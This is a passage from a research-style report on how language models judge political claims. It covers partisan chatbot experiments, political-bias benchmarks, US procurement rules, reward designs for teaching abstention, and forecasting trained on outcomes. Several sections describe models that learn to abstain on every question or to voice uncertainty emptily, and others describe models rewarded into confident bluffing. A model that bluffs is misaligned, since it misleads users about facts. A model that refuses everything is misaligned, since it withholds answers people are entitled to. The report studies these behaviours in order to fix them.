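There is evidence for both worries. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes an "implied truth" effect, in which people believe false content that has no warning label, and a "tainted truth" effect, in which mistaken warnings reduce trust in accurate content. But the first effect concerns missing labels, and a model that says "nobody has established this" has given a kind of label, which people may treat differently from silence.

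False balance comes from misdescribing the strength of the evidence, so a model can abstain without creating it. For example, it can call the origin of COVID-19 an open question and still say which way most of the scientific evidence points. False balance is harder to avoid when a platform shows only a one-word label, because "unverified" looks the same whether a claim is 10% or 70% likely to be true.

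### Responses to a partisan fact-checker

He and colleagues tested how people respond to right, wrong and inconclusive verdicts in experiments they reported in July 2026. They recruited 705 American adults and gave each eight political headlines, balanced between true and false and between left and right. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, discussed it with a chatbot, and rated it again.

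There were two chatbots, both built on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect left-leaning views, and the other did the same for the right. Each had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, for four headlines each. In the second, 293 people chose one. The average changes in trust were:

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, first / second study | False headlines, first / second study |
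|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

Wrongly calling a true headline false reduced trust in it about as much as correctly calling it true increased trust, which supports the worry about early verdicts. Labeling a false headline "Unverifiable" lowered trust in it 63% to 78% as much as correctly labeling it "False" did, so people didn't generally take "Unverifiable" as an endorsement.

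If these figures are typical, uneven abstention would do the most damage when the claims are true. Replacing a correct "True" with "Unverifiable" lowered trust in a headline by 1.56 points in the first study and 0.90 in the second. Replacing a correct "False" with "Unverifiable" raised trust by only 0.29 and 0.19 points. Party B in the opening example would therefore lose more from the model's abstentions on its true claims than Party A would gain from the abstentions on its false ones.

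The figures for "Unverifiable" are the least reliable in the table. They point in opposite directions for true headlines, and some of the changes were not statistically significant. Which headlines got that answer also depended on the chatbots, so those headlines may have been unusual.

The chatbot's perceived politics had surprisingly little effect. Trust in false headlines fell by similar amounts whether or not participants thought the chatbot shared their politics. For true headlines, its perceived politics mattered mainly when the headline favoured the side participants opposed. In the first study, when the chatbot correctly rated such a headline "True", trust rose less among participants who saw the chatbot as politically distant from them.

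People still preferred a chatbot from their own side when they could choose. In the second study, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

The experiment can't show what happens when political bias distorts a model's verdicts. Both chatbots had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and both labelled at least 80% of true headlines and 85% of false ones correctly. But people's trust also shifted when the chatbots were wrong, so users may not discount a biased model's mistakes.

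### What developers measure

Developers have started to publish tests of political bias, but these mostly cover how a model discusses politics, not when it gives a verdict on a factual claim. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions that cover 100 topics, each from five political angles. Another model grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing a political question without a valid reason.

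OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models, now old, scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure includes responses about recipes and code, so it is a poor measure of bias in political ones.

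The test left out web search, which a model needs for most claims about current events. Its paired questions also differ in more than political slant. One asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and its counterpart asks why the military doesn't make the borders safer. A model's replies to the two may therefore differ because of the questions themselves as well as bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to defend Democratic healthcare policy and one to defend Republican policy. A model scores well for even-handedness if it helps equally with both. Separate measures record how often it acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses:

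| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | | |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Blank cells mark figures missing from Anthropic's text. Newer models have replaced the ones tested here, but the method is still relevant. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, so one of the models graded itself. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one reply had not engaged with the request.

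The measure of opposing views gives credit for caveats and expressions of uncertainty. That is reasonable for a question about healthcare policy, but it would reward false balance on a question with a settled answer. Anthropic treats even-handedness as its main measure and says it wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking.

Neither company's test would reliably catch the model in the opening example, because neither compares the model's verdicts and abstentions on each party's true and false claims. Wilde and colleagues, whose own organisation evaluates models, also argue that developers are poorly placed to judge their own systems.

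### What the US government asks for

The US government requires the language models it buys to acknowledge uncertainty. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows agencies to buy only models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

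The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implemented the order that December and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must request basic documents, such as the developer's summary of the model's training and test results. They can choose whether to ask how developers instruct a model to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory, and how it scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. That last comparison comes closest to a test of abstention, since a good model should hold back on ambiguous questions and answer straightforward ones.

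The rules changed in 2026, mostly on neutrality. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, drafted a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the June draft still required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and banned embedding ideological judgments through training data, system prompts or other means. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that large technology companies objected to these principles.

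The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that it no longer includes the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty remains in almost the same words. The government may also run its own automated tests for bias and truthfulness and suspend a model at any time.

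The Pentagon has kept both principles. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a 20 October memo called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and gave purchasing staff contract language to enforce them.

The order's wording on uncertainty addresses only one of the two errors. It requires a model to acknowledge when information is incomplete, but information about almost every political claim is incomplete in some way, and the order doesn't specify how much evidence a verdict needs. A model could satisfy this wording by acknowledging uncertainty about everything, though it might fail the separate requirement to be truthful. Published confidence thresholds would fill this gap and fit the order, which lets companies be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's specifications and evaluations.

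It is also unclear who decides which information is reliable, and a government buying a model has its own position on many disputed claims. The White House's website presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. A model that tells a federal employee the question is still open would follow the executive order's wording but contradict the White House. An agency could guard against a conflict of interest by publishing its test questions and the evidence behind each expected answer, so that outsiders could check whether the model or the answer key was wrong.

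## Training a model to abstain

A government can require a model to acknowledge uncertainty, but many of the tests developers use give more credit for guessing than for abstaining. The most direct remedy is to change how both tests and training score the answer "I don't know".

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing was still the better strategy under grading that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, for an expected score of about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores 0. Abstaining is never the best response to a question graded this way, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

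The incentive to guess is stronger for true-or-false claims, because even random guesses earn half the points on average. Suppose a model assigns a 55% probability to the claim that a governor took a bribe. Its expected score is 0.55 points if it calls the claim true, 0.45 if it calls it false and 0 if it abstains.

Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on four frontier models of the time, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the factual questions in SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank GPT-5 lower with the safeguard than without it. When each wrong answer lost one point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 per 100 questions. The other three models showed the same pattern.

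Incentives don't explain all confident errors. Kalai and colleagues also show that after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, it will get some facts wrong even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in that text, they expect the model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. The guessing argument explains why later training doesn't remove such errors.

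Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, agrees that benchmarks should change but doubts that this would be enough. The training reward is separate from the benchmark score that helps a company decide which model to release, and honesty training has already reduced the problem even though the main benchmarks still give no credit for abstaining. This weakens the case that benchmarks are the main obstacle. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty for errors, so a test that states one differs from ordinary use.

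Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may also do little to make it abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that developers have to teach abstention during training.

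### Labelling what a model does not know

Zhang and colleagues published R-Tuning, an early method for training a model to abstain, in 2024. In this method, developers find the questions a model can't answer, replace the reference answers with "I don't know", and train the model to reproduce the new labels. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of it for comparison in *TruthRL*. They asked the model each question 256 times and changed the reference answer to "I don't know" if every response was wrong.

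Under this test, a model counts as knowing an answer if it gets it right at least once in 256 attempts. The test is even less useful for true-or-false claims, because a model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once.

The labels also describe the model before training, and training changes what it can do. Llama 3.1 8B originally solved 83% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K dataset. After Wei and colleagues trained it to give reference answers to factual questions, without any "I don't know" labels, it solved only 16%. If the problems it could originally solve had been labelled as known, most of those labels would have been wrong after training.

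Labels can become outdated in the other direction too. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded the same model only for right answers and raised its accuracy on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people had typed into Google, from 39% to 56%. Labels for political claims can also become outdated because the news may settle a claim while the model stays the same.

### Rewards for abstaining

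In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This doesn't require fixed labels of what the model knows. What the model learns about abstaining depends on how the grader scores each kind of response.

- TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.
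- Mohamadi and colleagues' method, reinforced hesitation, is the same except that the developer chooses the penalty for a wrong answer, written λ.
- *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for either a right answer or a statement of uncertainty, and 0 for an error.
- KARL looks at all the model's responses to a question. If any of them is right, abstaining costs a point, and if none is, abstaining earns one.
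- Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model give an answer and a confidence, q. It earns 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that 1 or 0. The squared gap is called the Brier penalty.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the last rule by averaging the answer-or-abstain score over every threshold. A program can then abstain for the model whenever q is below a chosen threshold.

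| Reward rule | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reinforced hesitation, λ = 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| KARL, if some response is right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| KARL, if no response is right | – | −1 | 1 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty, q = 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | – |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty, q = 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | – |

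Some of these rules would work badly for true-or-false claims. TruthRL's break-even confidence is 50%, and the more likely of two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a model that maximised TruthRL's reward would never need to abstain on such a claim. With λ = 3, the break-even confidence is 75%, so the model would abstain whenever the probability that the claim was true was between 25% and 75%.

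KARL has a similar problem. If a model guesses eight verdicts on a claim at random, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. KARL would then treat the claim as one the model can answer and penalise it for abstaining.

The Brier version suits these claims better because the model can report 55% confidence, and a threshold then determines whether it answers or abstains. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the model can't improve its expected score by overstating its confidence.

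### What the trained models did

All the methods reduced errors, usually at some cost in coverage. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions (CRAG) with retrieved documents | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| TruthRL | Same | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Reinforced hesitation, λ = 0 | Qwen3.5-4B, harder problems from the MATH set | 89% | 11% | About 0% |
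| Reinforced hesitation, λ = 1 | Same | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Reinforced hesitation, λ = 10 | Same | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| None | Llama 3.1 8B, NQ | 39% | 55% | 6% |
| TruthRL's reward, as run by Gao and colleagues | Same | 35% | 12% | 54% |
| KARL | Same | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Reinforced hesitation with λ = 1 seems worthwhile, since it nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. Whether λ = 10 is better depends on how much harm an error does. If each wrong answer subtracts 10 points, the λ = 10 model scores 35 per 100 questions and the λ = 1 model scores 25.

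Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL balances accuracy and errors better than TruthRL's reward, but that conclusion depends on how their reliability score weighs the two. On NQ, KARL gave 7.8 percentage points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The same issue affects Wei and colleagues' claim that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. They also tried −0.5 and 0.5, and judged the results by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also gives abstention a score of 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, at 3 points per 100 questions against −2 for the model trained with 0.

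None of these models states a probability, so they have no calibration error of the usual kind. Wu and colleagues' model does. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems and compared the Brier reward with an ordinary reward for right answers:

| | Ordinary reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: accuracy | 71% | 76% |
| AIME 2024: calibration error | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| BeyondAIME: accuracy | 36% | 40% |
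| BeyondAIME: calibration error | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Both tests consist of competition maths problems, and BeyondAIME's are much harder. The Brier reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, though the calibration gap on BeyondAIME remained large. This model's abstention rate depends on the threshold.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared reinforced hesitation with their own RLCR-style model on MATH. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but reinforced hesitation scored higher when they did, especially when the penalty was large. However, it requires a separate model for each penalty. When they trained one model on several penalties and stated the penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. Wu and colleagues also tried stating the threshold during training, but it had little effect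 on their model's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method meant to fix this.

### Training compared with a filter

A developer could filter a model's answers instead of training it to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, from October 2026, compares the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, using short factual questions and thresholds of 65% and 85%.

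Like Moon's program, the filter uses a formula fitted on 500 questions to turn the model's judgement of its own answer into a probability. The researchers also trained a separate selector for the same job, using 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong, to teach it to predict which were right. They then used four reinforcement-learning recipes to train the answering model itself to abstain.

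The scores below are points per 100 questions, averaged over both thresholds. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns 0:

| | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | NQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | −14.1 | 79% | 43% | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement-learning recipe | 0.9 | 28% | 22% | −2.3 |
| Calibrated filter | 2.4 | 20% | 23% | −3.1 |
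| Learned selector | 4.2 | 31% | 15% | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning worked far better than telling the model the threshold, but on TriviaQA all four reinforcement-learning recipes scored below the simple filter. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the recipes' results varied a lot between training runs. The evidence that the selector beats the filter is stronger, with a 99% interval of 1.0 to 2.6 points for its advantage. Training three selectors took under two hours, while the 12 reinforcement-learning runs took almost 24.

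The selector did better because it ranked the answers better. Refitting the filter's formula on the selector's 8,000 examples didn't help, since the formula can't change the order of the scores. At the 85% threshold, the original filter let through only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector let through 21%, of which 89% were right.

This doesn't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained on only 504 questions, and their grader accepted only exact matches with the reference answers. When they reviewed 150 responses, a sample not meant to represent the whole test, they found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. A reward that penalises correct answers can teach a model to abstain too much.

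For political claims, an outside selector still seems the better place to start. A developer can change its threshold without retraining the model, and can save blocked verdicts for auditors to check. But when calibrated on TriviaQA, neither the filter nor the selector did better on NQ than always abstaining.

### Abstaining on everything

Training can also teach a model to stop answering. Suppose a model trained with TruthRL's reward gives three wrong answers to a hard question and abstains once. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstention is 0.75 above average and training reinforces it. Gao and colleagues found that groups of responses like this, with no right answers, dominate what the model learns about abstention early in training. The model learns that abstaining is safe before it learns to answer. In one of their setups, it soon abstained on every question. All its responses then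 earned the same reward, so it had nothing more to learn from.

Training can also eliminate abstention, as it did when Gao and colleagues began by rewarding only right answers. Rewarding abstention in a second stage had no effect, because the model never abstained and so never received the reward.

In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles, a small model trained with a penalty of λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training but on only 10% by step 300. A developer who had stopped early would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

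How often a model abstains also depends on training details other than the reward. Wei and colleagues used TruthRL's reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, and it abstained on about 52% of NQ questions. When Gao and colleagues used the same reward to train the model on NQ, it abstained on 83%.

### Confidence and wording that do not transfer

Wu and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on SimpleQA and described its calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, a level similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means its average confidence was about 50%. With a threshold of 50%, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 54% of the time, whereas always abstaining would have been right 94% of the time. Some of the improvement transferred, but not enough to make the model's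 confidence reliable.

A model can also learn to say "I don't know" to certain kinds of question, regardless of how likely it is to answer them correctly. Gao and colleagues used R-Tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on NQ, then gave it multiple-choice science questions. It abstained on 88% of them and got 10% right. The same model trained on NQ without the "I don't know" labels got 78% right, so most of those abstentions were unnecessary.

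Rewarding expressions of uncertainty can encourage a model to express uncertainty about everything. Under the rule in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a model could earn full marks this way. In practice, Qwen3-8B didn't do this. It abstained on 55% of the questions in one factual test and 28% in a harder science test, and it lost less than 15% of its original accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that keeping its confident right answers was the smallest change to its behaviour that earned the reward.

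A developer can test whether a model's abstentions are empty wording by making it answer the questions on which it abstained. If it is as accurate on those questions as on the others, its abstentions carry no information about what it knows.

### Claims without an answer key

All these methods need a known answer at training time, and an unsettled political claim doesn't have one. Mohamadi and colleagues leave tasks whose answers can't be checked exactly to future work. Developers could wait for claims to resolve and then compute the rewards, or they could train on settled claims and hope that the model also abstains appropriately on open ones.

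Training on settled claims teaches a model to recognize what it doesn't know, but not what nobody knows yet. Every question in TriviaQA, for example, has a known answer. If the model can search the web during training, it will find most of the answers and have few reasons to abstain. It could then learn that a longer search always produces a verdict, which is untrue of unsettled questions such as the origin of COVID-19.

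As-of labels can avoid this problem. A developer gives the model only the evidence available on a stated date and rewards it for matching the verdict that evidence supported, including "not enough information". The same claim can appear with evidence from two dates and a different label for each, so the model has to read the evidence instead of recognising the topic. None of the methods above trains on such labels, so their results may not carry over.

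A reward for this might work as follows, with a penalty of 3 for an unsupported or mistaken verdict:

| As-of label | Model says "true" | Model says "false" | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| False | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Not enough information | −3 | −3 | 1 |

Suppose the model is sure the label isn't "false" and thinks there is a 70% chance it is "true". The expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 for saying "true" and 0.3 for abstaining, so the model should abstain. Saying "true" has the higher expected reward only when the chance is above 80%, compared with 75% when abstaining always earns 0.

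The mix of dates in the training data also matters. A model trained only on LiveFact's earliest date, when 84% of claims were ambiguous, could earn 84% of the maximum reward by always abstaining. Training on all three dates would reduce the share of ambiguous labels to about half.

The greatest risk is that the 80% in this example refers to the chance that the labellers would say "true", not the chance that the claim is true. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 85% likely. Labellers who require 80% will mark it "true", while labellers who require 95% will mark it "not enough information". A model trained on the stricter labels will learn to abstain on such claims, adopting a threshold that nobody chose openly. Changing the penalty won't fix this, because the threshold is built into the labels. If the labellers are stricter about one party's claims, the model will also learn to abstain more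 often on that party's claims.

The experts in NewsBench often agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to judge a claim, so this is likely to happen in practice. Taking a majority vote of their labels would produce a threshold somewhere in the middle, but the developer wouldn't know where.

It would be safer to ask labellers for a probability instead of a verdict. If the Brier penalty measures the gap between the model's probability and the labellers', the model does best by predicting their average estimate. The developer can then set the threshold separately and publish it. The model would still learn any mistakes the labellers share about how strong the evidence is, but it wouldn't learn their views on how much evidence a verdict needs.

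If a developer has only the labellers' verdicts, it can estimate each labeller's threshold by mixing in claims whose probability is easy to calculate. For example, if 52% of 1,000 randomly chosen voters support a policy, and there is no other evidence, the chance that a majority of all voters support it is about 90%. A labeller who marks "most voters support this policy" as true has a threshold below 90%, and one who marks it "not enough information" has a higher one.

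## Training on outcomes that arrive later

Once a claim resolves, a developer can reward the model according to what happened, so the reward doesn't depend on how strictly a labeller judges the evidence. Because waiting for outcomes would make training slow, researchers mostly use questions that have already resolved and hide the answers from the model.

### Scoring one forecast

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, asked a model whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. Their question came from a test, but training follows the same steps and adds the last one:

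1. Pick a date before the question resolved, here 11 June.
2. Freeze the evidence, so that the model can read only what was public by then.
3. Have the model research the question and give a probability. It said 20%.
4. Reveal the outcome, which was "no".
5. Score the probability with a proper scoring rule, and adjust the model to make better-scoring responses more likely.

The usual rule is the Brier score, the same squared gap as the Brier penalty, so lower is better. The last column assumes that 70% of similar claims are true:

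| Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |

If a claim turns out to be true, a forecast of 95% scores better than one of 70%, even if the evidence justified only 70%. Over many similar claims the luck averages out, so forecasting 70% scores best and forecasting 95% scores worse than forecasting 50%.

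A good score on one question is weak evidence of good reasoning. The Iran forecast scored 0.04 even though the model's reasoning still referred to what Trump might do "if elected 2024", and a filter meant to hide later information had blocked the first two pages the model tried to open.

Some developers score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more than the Brier score does. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), from the forecasting company Mantic, reports that the Brier score made training more stable, perhaps because its penalty can't exceed 1.

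Training with a proper scoring rule can still make a model overconfident if the training method distorts the scores. One common method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and divides the differences in score by their spread. Suppose 90% of similar claims are true and the model's estimates vary between 85% and 95%. When a claim is true, 95% scores better by 0.02. When it is false, 85% scores better by 0.18. Without the division, these effects balance, because 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.18, and the model stays near 90%. Dividing by the spread makes both gaps the same size, so training raises the model's estimate nine times for every time it lowers it, and the estimate drifts towards certainty.

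Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, their model put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the division worsened a model's probabilities but barely changed how often its favoured outcome was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. A model that is nearly always certain will almost never abstain, because its confidence will rarely fall below the threshold for doing so.

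### What the trained models achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated ones. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, combining seven forecasts for each. It scored 0.190, where lower is better, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model that is now old. The market's prices did better than both models, scoring 0.151.

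*Future-as-Label*, a follow-up by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), used only 5,120 questions, all generated from news. A separate model with access to later articles determined what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. Afifi and colleagues let the model do its own searches during training, whereas earlier researchers had collected the evidence beforehand.

| | Model size | Brier score, before and after training | Calibration error, before and after |
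|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14B | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026, on human-written questions | 32B | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Afifi and colleagues, 2026 | 35B | Not stated → 0.254 | 0.185 → 0.128 |

The rows use different questions, so a lower Brier score in one row doesn't mean a better forecaster. Calibration improved in all three.

Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their model beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). That gap is tiny for a test of 265 questions, and both models did slightly worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market still scored 0.189. The drop in calibration error is better evidence that training helped.

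After training, the model also gave a probability for almost all questions, up from 79%. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score, so a forecast of 50% always earned 0.75, while giving no forecast earned 0.55. This reward gives a model no incentive to abstain, so any abstention has to come from a separate threshold.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate about 52,000 questions with more than two possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to name an answer and state its confidence. On 302 later questions, its probabilities scored better than those of the much larger gpt-oss-120b, though some larger models named the right answer more often.

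Chandak and colleagues' choice of reward had a large effect on abstention. When they used a version of the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. A guess that had a 10% chance of being right, and was marked "10%", earned 0.01 points on average, against 0 for "Unknown". Adding a point for each right answer raised that average to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The researchers wanted the guesses because a model learns more by making them. A guess marked "10%" does little harm, but if a chatbot showed users the answer without the number, this reward would again encourage bluffing.

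Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 forecasting questions. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score with Mantic's research and forecasting tools rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Without the tools, it gained only about 3 points. The result is less certain because the training questions run to December 2025, while the test questions come from the second quarter of that year, so the model may have learned about the test period from later outcomes.

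### One outcome, several dates

A political claim may stay open for months while evidence accumulates, and a developer can score a forecast from each stage against the same outcome. Ye and colleagues did this with 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome, and their questions often had several. Spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771. Training on one date per event improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.668, and using several dates per event improved it to 0.626.

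Using several dates helped early forecasts most, with a benefit of 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before a question closed and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. That is encouraging for unsettled claims, though part of the benefit may come from having almost four times as many training cases.

Ye and colleagues also separated finding evidence from interpreting it. They took the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave both sets to several readers. The readers scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. So most of the improvement came from turning evidence into a probability, which is the skill a model needs to decide whether to abstain.

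### Comparison with human forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast nearly as well as the best humans. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a team of ten professionals answer the same questions as AI systems before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the professionals had beaten the ten best systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual system.

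These results are only indirect evidence about training on outcomes, because competitors often get good results from ordinary models. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, 34 of 39 developers surveyed in autumn 2025 used a frontier model, and most of the winners combined several forecasts. Outcome-trained models may be most useful when their forecasts are combined with those of other models. In the best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found, two came from its trained model, whose errors differed from those of the others.

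In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the Institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

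Some of the models' apparent forecasting skill may come from copying market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the ForecastBench questions that come with a market price and found that none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten it. In Afifi and colleagues' tests, every model that could see the market price scored close to the market. A model that checks political claims usually can't copy a price, because most of those claims have no market.

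### How the future leaks into the past

Leakage can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. A model trained with leakage also learns to expect clearer evidence than it will have when a claim is still unsettled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways leakage happens.

Search engines can leak later information into a model's evidence. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and a search engine's ranking reflects what people care about today. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A model asked to judge the origin of COVID-19 from early evidence could pick up a hint from the ranking alone.

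Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of live search, and included only articles published at least a month before a question resolved. Search software that has learned from later text can still bias the ranking of articles in a fixed archive, so Paleka and colleagues suggest older software or simple word matching, though these give worse results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for using numerical data as they stood on the forecast date, since governments later revise figures such as unemployment.

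Filters are more convenient but can remove too much. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, dropped pages with late dates and had another model, Claude Haiku, judge what remained. If a filter also removes legitimate evidence, as may have happened in the Iran example, the model being trained has less evidence than a real user could find.

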